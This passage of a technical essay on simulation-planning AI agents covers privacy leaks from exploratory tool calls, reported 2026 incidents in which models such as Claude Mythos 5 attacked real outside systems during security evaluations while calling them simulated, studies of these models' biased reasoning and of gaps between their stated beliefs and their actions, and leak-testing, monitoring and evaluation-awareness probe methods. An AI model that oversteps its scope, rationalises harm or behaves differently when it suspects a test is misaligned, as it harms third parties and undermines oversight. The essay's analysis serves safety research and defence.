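In one example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law to answer the question. To save time, it also searches for free apartments, looks up eviction law and queries a service for loan rates. It uses none of the extra results, and the user sees an ordinary reply. But the companies that received the requests can infer that someone may be facing eviction and short of money, although the user never mentioned either. In simulation terms, this is close to a side effect that reveals something to the outside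 world, except that the exploratory calls are real.

To define the extra disclosure, let $S$ be all the calls the agent made and $C$ the calls it ended up using. $O_i(S)$ is what observer $i$ recorded, and $O_i(C)$ is what the same observer would have recorded without the guessing. The difference is

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C)$$

The agent can't shrink $\Delta_i$ when it commits, because the observer already has the record. Restricting early calls to read-only tools doesn't solve the problem either, because a search company sees the words of a query even if the search changes nothing there. Policies that let web searches run in full, like the example for PASTE, have this gap.

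Mohammadi and colleagues compared twelve policies. For the clearest test, they wrote 30 tasks, each with a fixed plan and a sensitive topic that the user hadn't stated. Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the observer, reading the calls and then trying to pick the topic from a list.

| Policy | Topics identified |
|---|---|
| No early calls | 44% |
| All early calls | 97% |
| Early calls only to tools that read | 97% |
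| Early calls only to approved tools | 97% |
| Removing sensitive text from the record afterwards | 97% |
| Rewriting sensitive requests in general terms first | 53% |
| Sending early requests to a local substitute | 42% |

Only the last two policies helped, because they change what leaves the agent's computer. The first row shows that the calls an agent needs also reveal a lot.

The size of the leak depends heavily on the test. When a language model chose the early calls itself, the observer identified 49% of the topics, compared with 4% after rewriting and none with the substitute. In a larger test with 150 possible topics, the figures were 10%, 3% and 0%. The three policies ranked in the same order throughout, including when several other models served as the observer.

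The protection also depends on labels that mark which requests are sensitive. The program that assigned them agreed poorly with a stronger model's judgement, scoring 0.10 for the sensitivity of search terms, where 1 is perfect agreement. A real deployment would need much better labels. The early calls cut the time taken by 5.4% in a test with one tool and 12.3% in a test with several, so waiting seems the better choice for a question about health or debts.

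### Trying things out on live websites

An agent that searches by trial on a live website has the same problem. It clicks a link instead of simulating the click, looks at the new page, goes back and tries another link. From the agent's side this resembles a rollout, because it returns to the page where it started, but the website's server has received every click.

Restoring a snapshot may undo little of what an agent has done. In the Atomix experiments, snapshots for the website tasks saved the page, the browsing history and the text in forms, but not the state of the server. If a branch had posted a comment or placed an order, restoring the snapshot would have brought back the earlier page without removing the comment or cancelling the order. Even a branch that only reads leaves a record of what it looked at.

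A builder who controls the website can avoid this by letting the agent practise on a copy whose server can also be reset. For other people's websites, a world model that runs on the agent's own computer lets it explore without contacting anyone, but the model's predictions contain the errors that Imgrund and colleagues measured. The agent then has to correct those errors with a fresh reading of the live website before it commits, which sends a request that the server can record. If the agent compares ten flights in simulation and checks only the best one on the airline's website, the airline learns about one possible trip instead of ten.

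## When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

Gates, provenance labels and commit checks all depend on someone knowing which environment is real. In a mode error, the agent gets this wrong. In 2026, several agents in security tests treated the open internet as part of an exercise. Investigations of these incidents give unusually detailed evidence of how mode errors arise and what stops them.

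### Security tests with an open connection

On 30 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The companies in the exercises were fictional, and the prompt told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look.

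Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems installed harmful software that it had published, and it got into a security company's database | Simulated |
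| An internal research model | It got into one outside system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It copied and altered user records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |

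Mythos 5 and the internal research model made a mode error in the strict sense. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. The early Opus 4.6 never called its environment a simulation.

None of these agents was running rollouts in its own world model. An agent that does has an advantage, because the surrounding program can label the simulated calls for it. In the incidents, the only information about what was simulated came from the prompt, and it was false.

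The comparison is useful when the program's information is missing or wrong, such as when someone has connected a practice server to live data. The agent then has to work out from its observations whether they are real, as the Claude models did. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. An agent that spends most of its steps in rollouts could acquire a similar habit. The percentages below come from security exercises, so they don't measure how often other agents would make this error.

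### An honest mistake or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false beliefs. The models had read that they had no internet access, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so the realism of a target was not clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the program that runs the model).

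This is a reasonable argument for the beginning of a run. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence $D$ changes the odds that an environment is real as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid D)}{P(\text{sim} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{real})}{P(D \mid \text{sim})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})}$$

Suppose the prompt leads an agent to consider a simulation 1,000 times as likely as reality, and the agent then sees something twice as likely to occur in reality as in a simulation. The odds are still 500 to 1 in favour of a simulation. It would take ten independent signs this strong to make the odds about even, and the signs aren't independent, because one very good replica would explain them all. The agent could therefore sincerely mistake reality for a simulation for quite a while.

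Mythos 5 sometimes wrongly treated signs of reality as evidence of a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would not be okay. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as proof of a staged environment. When automated security scanners installed the software, it described them as scripted actors.

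In September, Anthropic conceded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that they were based on what the models said they believed. An agent's own account was a poor guide, as it was with the patient CW, whose hands moved unnoticed during imagined movements. Anthropic now identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did.

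The two explanations call for different remedies. Better information should prevent a genuine mistake, but if the model is generating justifications for continuing, that information may change what it writes but not what it does.

### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

To see how Mythos 5 handled evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise did not address whether they were real.

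Two differences in setup explain part of this gap. The fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access, and they were answering a direct question, whereas in the run the researchers counted only what the model brought up unprompted.

The change in the model's answers during the run is harder to excuse. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, out of nearly 1,900, that share had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the software was published, even though the model had kept receiving evidence that the environment was real. Later, after the model condensed its history to save space, the share rose back to about 40%. Its stated belief probably depended in part on how the history was worded.

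The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when promised that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% without the promise).

In another experiment, the researchers restarted the model just before it committed to its plan and added signs of a real system to the tool results. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with these signs, compared with about 11% without them. Yet it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way.

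Only an unambiguous statement made a large difference. When a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued on its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

In these results, Mythos 5 behaved as though a target was simulated until someone proved otherwise. Neither explanation fully accounts for this. A mistaken model should have become more careful as evidence that the target was real grew, but Mythos 5 didn't. It did respond to the unambiguous statement, which a model indifferent to harm would have ignored.

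### A model that checked whether the internet was real

The internal research model examined more closely whether its environment was real. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it, the model reached the internet. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real. It found, for example, that the security certificates were genuine but that some replies seemed too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and later assumed that neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets.

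Anthropic found a bias here too. The model in the run judged 31% of the evidence to be a sign of a real system, while fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence that way. Careful testing doesn't help much when the model discounts the results like this. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the wrong conclusion was not a rare accident.

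In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that this model stopped once it recognised a real company. So the researchers replayed that moment many times, for up to ten actions each, and counted how often the model backed off.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company's details look invented | 0% |
| The model's reasoning begins by stating that the environment is simulated | 0% |
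| The model's reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| The model's reasoning begins by stating that the environment is real | 100% |

The original outcome was evidently lucky, but how lucky depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time ($1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$). If a run that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

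The last row shows that the model's actions depended on its stated conclusion. But the researchers had written that conclusion into the model's reasoning, which is a much stronger intervention than leaving evidence for it to find. When they instead showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it attacked none of the targets it had found, but it always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

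The model's stated intentions did not reliably predict its actions either. The researchers asked it 300 times whether it would proceed if it was certain that its target was real. It said no 225 times but proceeded in 210 of those cases, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

### What the models' internal activity suggests

A model's internal activity might show that it represented its targets as real even when its text did not. Anthropic used two tools to look for signs of this. A *natural language autoencoder* describes in words what a pattern of activity seems to represent. The *template lens* measures how closely a pattern resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word.

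Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text never raised the possibility. The template lens showed activity associated with words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

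Anthropic considers this weak evidence. The autoencoder can invent content, and the template lens gives scores only for single words. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the figure from a run that really was simulated, because that would show how often the tool reports reality by mistake.

The signs of deliberate rationalisation are weaker still. They appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and in 10 of the internal model's 210 contradictory answers. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" may also only summarise the text, since the model was writing a justification. The experiments with altered transcripts are better evidence of biased reasoning, because they don't depend on interpreting the model's internal activity.

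### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. This time the internet connection was open on purpose so that the models could download tools, and nobody had told them not to use it for anything else. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

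In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible within its limits, but the model also overstepped them in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

AISI was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. It said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent believed the situation was fictional.

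In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Its summaries of its own history repeated such terms, and so recorded a guess about other people as fact. This resembles the record leak on the server, where a summary recorded a simulated copy of the backups as a real one.

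The researchers restarted the model from a more neutral summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator without internet access answered all the model's calls. With about four clarifications, the model usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued in every sample, even with all 16. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was far more effective but still failed to stop the model in 3 of 25 samples.

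Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of seven often continued even though they said a real person would be harmed. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. The inconsistency therefore depends partly on the wording of the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. They found none for thinking the maintainer was real. Some were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that every other route was blocked, so the person on the remaining route must be part of the exercise. This argument seems to get stronger each time a legitimate route fails, so a task with no solution can push an agent towards a mode error.

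In Anthropic's experiment, a single line about a live host stopped the original attack every time, whereas 16 clarifications in AISI's experiment did not. The line was in the latest tool result, while the clarifications were in a summary that also described an attack already under way. Position may explain some of the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks, so they can't show how much.

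METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR doesn't appear to have published findings on the Anthropic incidents or the AISI case by early December 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess a separate August report by Anthropic for METR, and they worked from that report alone. The main accounts of the incidents therefore still come from the organisations whose tests went wrong, although AISI and Anthropic analysed the AISI case separately.

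### Telling an agent what it may do

Facts about what is real seem to guide these models less reliably than statements about what they are allowed to do. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example because it had already identified its target as real. Anthropic restarted it with different additions to the transcript.

| Addition | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
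| A record showing a business registered years ago | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23%, almost always only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In AISI's tests, 16 facts had not stopped Mythos 5 in any sample, but the explicit prohibition again stopped it in 22 of 25. A builder should therefore list the systems an agent may access, rather than expect a description such as "this is a simulation" to imply the limits.

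The list can lose its effect as the agent works. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Turns by the model since the message | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No message | 0% |

The researchers suspect a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. This would also help explain why evidence that the environment was real had so little influence late in the run. A program could counter the effect by repeating the scope immediately before any call that reaches a new system. Anthropic did not test repeated reminders, and a model might learn to ignore a message it sees hundreds of times. Even at its best, the reminder failed one time in ten, so it can't replace a gate that blocks every unlisted address.

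An agent also needs something acceptable to do when it can't complete the task. In one replay, the instructions allowed the internal research model to end the task with a particular command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and the model gave a valid reason. The model used this exit within four turns in every run that started when its target disappeared, but within ten turns in only 40% of runs that started from its later deliberation about the internet. An exit seems to work better before the agent has found another way to continue.

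The agent's command for aborting a run also has to work. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and recognised that the exercise was over. It tried to abort, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in the meantime broke into a machine that belonged to someone else. Before the first run, builders can test the abort command and check whether the task has a permitted solution.

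Training can make stopping more likely. In some of Anthropic's training tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. A version of the model trained on more of these and similar tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, and Anthropic has not found a single cause for the model's behaviour.

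### Newer models in simulated replications

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Two earlier released models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had lower rates of 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an exception in this test, and the results don't show steady progress across models.

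AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%, compared with 7% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios named a permitted target, so stating the scope once at the start was evidently not enough to keep some models within it.

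Both tests are limited by having to be simulations so that nobody gets hurt. A model is therefore right when it concludes that its surroundings aren't real. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may not reflect how it would behave on the real internet.

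The low figures are uncertain for a related reason. Mythos 5 rarely considered that someone might be testing its conduct (2% of runs), while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models have become safer or better at recognising such tests. If the models behave well because they suspect a test, they might behave differently when they don't suspect one.

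### Whether safety should ever rest on the agent's belief

AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. In October, AISI (2026) added that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A broader rule would be that safety should never depend on what an agent believes about its environment.

One argument for the rule applies even to a perfectly honest agent. A good enough simulation produces the same observations as reality, so the agent cannot tell the two apart by reasoning about what it observes. Developers of world models are trying to get as close to such a simulation as they can. Attackers could exploit the same difficulty by planting signs that a real system is a test.

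The incidents also show that an agent's belief about whether it is in a simulation can shift towards whatever lets it continue the task, and that others can't easily check that belief. Mythos 5's reasoning was persuasive enough that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the attack. The problem may also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that its models expressed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic.

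The main objection is that containment also fails. Anthropic's incidents began with everyone wrongly believing that a containment barrier was in place, which left only the model's judgement to limit the damage. The internal research model did eventually stop because it concluded that a company was real. Many agents also work in real systems with real permissions, where fixed rules cannot cover every harmful action. For these reasons, Anthropic argues that Claude should behave appropriately even when the other safeguards fail.

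Another objection is that an agent required to treat everything as real can't do some useful work. It might refuse a legitimate security exercise, or refuse to simulate deleting backups when the simulation is meant to find out what the deletion would destroy.

The objections are good reasons to train agents to recognise reality, but not to relax a safeguard when an agent thinks it is in a simulation. If it believes that a target is real, it can stop, and a mistake costs only some lost work. If it believes that a target is simulated and acts on this, a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. Let $p$ be the chance that the target is real, $L$ the harm if it is and $B$ the benefit of going ahead. The action is worth taking only if

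$$pL < B$$

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put $p$ at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. Even at 2%, proceeding would be justified only if the harm were less than fifty times the benefit, and breaking into a stranger's systems to complete an exercise does far more harm than that. Being unsure whether the internet was real was therefore enough reason for the model to stop.

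The rule barely limits an agent that plans with its own world model, because the agent can try destructive actions there and treat every other call as real. Security testers have a harder job because they want the model they are testing to attack something, but they can block network connections to anything outside the exercise.

Under this rule, an agent misled by the word "test" in the server's name would still have to observe that a copy of the backups exists before deleting them. If the server really were a test server, the agent would have made one unnecessary copy.

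## Testing for leaks and watching for them in use

Builders still have to test whether their gates, labels and commit checks work. The agent may not detect a leak, so a test has to record what reached the real environment, much as sleep laboratories record the muscle activity of people who act out their dreams without knowing it.

The test below applies ordinary software-testing methods to the four failures. Few studies measure these failures directly in agents, so the main support for the test is reasoning about how such agents work.

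### A test procedure

The test needs an expendable "real" environment, such as a spare machine that the executor treats exactly as it would the company's server. The machine should have no internet connection, since the test may cause real damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends checking such isolation by having the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this check closely, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

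1. **Record the state.** Save a list of all files with a checksum for each (a short code calculated from the file's contents), along with database records and sent messages.
2. **Plant markers.** Put a unique invented name into each simulated branch.
3. **Simulate only.** Give the agent tasks to plan but not carry out, and commit nothing.
4. **Compare.** Record the state again and look for differences.
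5. **Search for the markers.** Look in the executor's log, the outgoing network traffic and the agent's saved notes.
6. **Match calls to commits.** In a second round, let the agent carry out its plans, and check that every executed call has a commit.
7. **Switch off one gate at a time.** Repeat the test to see what the other gates catch.

Because nothing is committed in step 3, any call that reaches the executor is a leak, even if the agent labelled it as real. Calls that a gate blocked are also worth counting, since they show how often the agent depends on it.

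A machine also changes by itself, for example when it writes to a log file. Running it for the same length of time without the agent shows which differences to ignore. The comparison still misses actions that leave no lasting change, such as deleting a file and then restoring it.

Markers can catch some of these cases. On the server, the world model's directory listing in branch 3 might include a folder called "accounts-harlow", which exists nowhere else. If that name turns up in the executor's log, something imagined in branch 3 has reached the real machine. The commit record helps explain how. If the call has no commit, it was probably a simulated call that went to the wrong place, but if it has one, the agent may have deliberately acted on a folder it took to be real.

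The names should look ordinary, because random characters could reveal the test. The search also has to run on outgoing requests before they are encrypted, and it will miss any marker the agent has paraphrased.

For step 6, the program gives each commit a number and stores it where the model can't write. The executor logs this number with the call. Each executed call should match exactly one commit, with the same tool and the same details. No commit should produce two calls unless the program deliberately retried the call.

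The log has to come from the program that routes the calls. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot agent that uses the same tool names, inputs and response types in a simulator and on a physical robot. Because the interface is the same, the agent's own transcript can't show whether the simulated or the physical robot moved.

Natural errors may be too rare to test the gates in step 7, so the tester can deliberately send simulated calls towards the real tools. Suppose 10,000 such calls reach two gates and each gate misses 10, including one that both miss. If the gates failed independently, a shared miss would occur in only about one such test in a hundred, so even one is a good reason to look for a common cause.

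Step 7 should also check that logging continues when a gate is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful content and the logging of flagged traffic, so finding that traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts. Testing only what the filter blocked would not have revealed that the same setting also controlled logging.

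### What each test can reveal

| Test | Execution leak | Record leak | Mode error | Simulation side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing states | Yes, if it leaves a lasting change | No | No | Yes, if it leaves a lasting change |
| Searching for markers | Yes, if the call contains a marker | Yes, if a marker appears in a real call or in notes without its label | No | Yes, if a marker appears in outgoing traffic |
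| Matching calls to commits | Yes, unless the agent's mistake also produced a commit | No | No | Only if the simulator makes calls through the executor |
| Switching off gates | Shows which gates stop it | Shows whether label checks stop it | Shows what still limits the damage | Shows whether the isolation holds |

Record leaks need a further check because many imagined results contain no marker. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests for a related fault, in which an agent invents the use of a tool. It counts a run as fabricated if the step log shows that no tool returned anything but the final answer reports an action or result from a tool. Statements of intent and refusals don't count. The same rule would catch an agent that reports copying the backups after only simulating it, but not if another tool call had returned something during the run. A stricter version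 would check each claim against the log separately.

The study that proposed that rule compared it with the judgements of two language models on 734 runs, and presents the comparison as provisional until people have labelled the runs. It also tested four models on the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools, to see whether the simulation affected the rate of fabrication. Differences of up to ten percentage points were defined in advance as unimportant. That margin is reasonable for a common fault, but a test for rare leaks would need a far narrower one.

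A mode error leaves accurate records, so the tester has to create misleading cues to reveal one. For example, a test could give the agent access to a server with "test" in its name that holds the only copy of some backups, and measure how often the agent deletes them without checking for another copy. The agent's statements about the server matter less, because Claude Mythos 5's statements predicted its actions poorly in the security tests.

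Such a test works only if the agent doesn't notice that the whole setting is artificial. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) shows how small the clues can be. Its agents looked after a simulated habitat, and in early experiments some worked out that it was a simulation. One recognised the software from the sensor names. Another clue was that two consecutive readings had the same timestamp.

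The researchers replaced the sensor names with those of realistic equipment and made the clock advance with every tool call. In the 672 runs they analysed afterwards, only three reports used the word "simulation" or a variant of it, and the agent didn't claim to be in one in any of them. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a change in what the agents wrote and can't guarantee that they thought the habitat was real.

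### How many clean trials are enough

A test with no leaks can't show that the leak rate is zero, but it can put a limit on it. If each trial leaks with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. For a limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

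A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a leak to show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 clean trials would happen only about 5% of the time. The number of trials needed is about 3 divided by the rate, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

The last column below applies each limit to an agent that makes 50,000 simulated calls a day.

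| Clean trials | Leak rate is below | Leaks per day could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |

A hundred clean trials are compatible with more than a thousand leaks a day. If one leak occurs during testing, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by $n$, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials to show the same limit of 1 in 10,000.

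These figures assume that each trial is a fresh chance to fail. Calls in the same run share a prompt, a history and a configuration, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of calls per run and $\rho$ measures how alike the calls in a run are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 300 runs of 100 calls each and $\rho = 0.1$, the 30,000 calls are worth only about 2,750 independent ones. The limit is then about 1 in 900. If $\rho$ is 1, the test amounts to 300 trials and the limit is 1 in 100.

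Anthropic had the same problem when it questioned Mythos 5 at different points in its run. Asking more often at the same points would have added little precision, because the answers at each point were strongly correlated.

Running more trials won't reveal a leak if the conditions that cause it never occur in the test. If an empty setting sends every simulated call to the real tools, 30,000 trials with the setting filled in won't detect the problem. GLM-5.1 misplaces tool calls mainly when prompts are long, so a test with short prompts could miss the fault. It is better to run fewer trials in each of many configurations, with prompts of different lengths and tasks that go wrong in different ways, than to repeat one convenient case.

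Testing the gates separately can reduce the number of trials needed. A simulated call leaks only if it is sent to a real tool and the gates then miss it. Suppose at most 1 simulated call in 100 is sent to a real tool, and the gates stop all of 3,000 calls that the tester deliberately misdirected. The gates then miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, which puts the leak rate below 1 in 100,000. This works only if the test calls resemble those misdirected in normal use, because a gate may stop every obvious deletion but miss a badly formatted one.

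### Why most alarms are false

Once the agent is in use, a detector can look for leaks among its calls. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 is a leak, and that the detector catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of normal calls. A million calls then contain 100 leaks, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal calls. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

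Even if the detector caught every leak, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. If it instead flagged only 1 normal call in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be right.

A second detector that rechecks every alarm could do nearly the same. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and made independent mistakes, it would confirm 98 real leaks and about 100 false alarms. But two language models that read the same misleading explanation won't make independent mistakes.

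It makes sense to start with checks that rarely raise false alarms. A program can check every call for a missing commit and every real log for invented names, since neither should appear in normal operation. These checks take little compute, and a slower detector can look for the leaks they miss. Reviewing only a sample is much less effective, since reading a random 1% of the runs will find about 1% of the leaks. Anthropic acknowledges that before the incidents it mostly reviewed samples of its evaluation transcripts after the fact.

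Large searches already work in stages. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, more than people could have read, and Claude then reviewed them. The four known incidents involved seven runs, or roughly one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts.

OpenAI has published figures for a monitor that checks its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months it covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real conversation triggered the highest level. Human reviewers can manage that many alerts, but the low number could mean either that little went wrong or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that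 employees had reported separately, which is useful evidence but covers only problems that someone had noticed.

### Reading the agent's internal activity

An execution leak is hardest to detect when the agent itself labels a simulated call as real. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, might help. If it could detect that the model was still treating the action as simulated, the program could stop the call.

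The closest research concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A leak detector needs to make a somewhat different distinction, between simulation and action. A test can have real effects, as the security incidents showed, and an agent in ordinary use may spend long periods simulating.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple probe could separate the two contexts, although nobody had trained the models to distinguish them. Later work extended this finding to more models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered 35 open models and found that the signal was usually strongest a little before the middle of the network.

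Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared a probe with what six open models wrote. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one version says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. The probe is the direction from one average activity pattern to the other, much like the motor-intent dimension that separates attempted from inner speech:

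$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\big)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the model's internal activity at the last token of prompt $x$. The further a new prompt's activity lies along $v$, the more it resembles ordinary use.

At each model's best layer, the probe separated real users' messages from test questions with an AUC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that the model suspected a test. The probe also barely predicted which answers contained such a sign. The correlation was at most 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction. Checking the text therefore can't replace using the probe, or vice versa.

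It is also unclear how much the direction affects a model's behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' activity towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned being tested more often. But in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a push at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of three models, and the researchers had to intervene at several layers at once to change it.

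More basically, such probes may detect only the format of a prompt. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that test questions usually look different from ordinary messages, for example because they are multiple choice. Devbunova trained a probe on one small Llama model in the usual way, then rewrote ordinary users' messages in the format of a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these messages as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts, so it was apparently recognising the layout.

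A second probe, trained on both formats in both contexts, made this mistake for only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test prompts. But its training and test examples came from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections. Examples from new sources would be a better test.

The objection applies to how Heidari and colleagues tested their probe, because the test questions and users' messages came from different collections. It applies less to how they built the probe, since both prompts in each pair have the same format.

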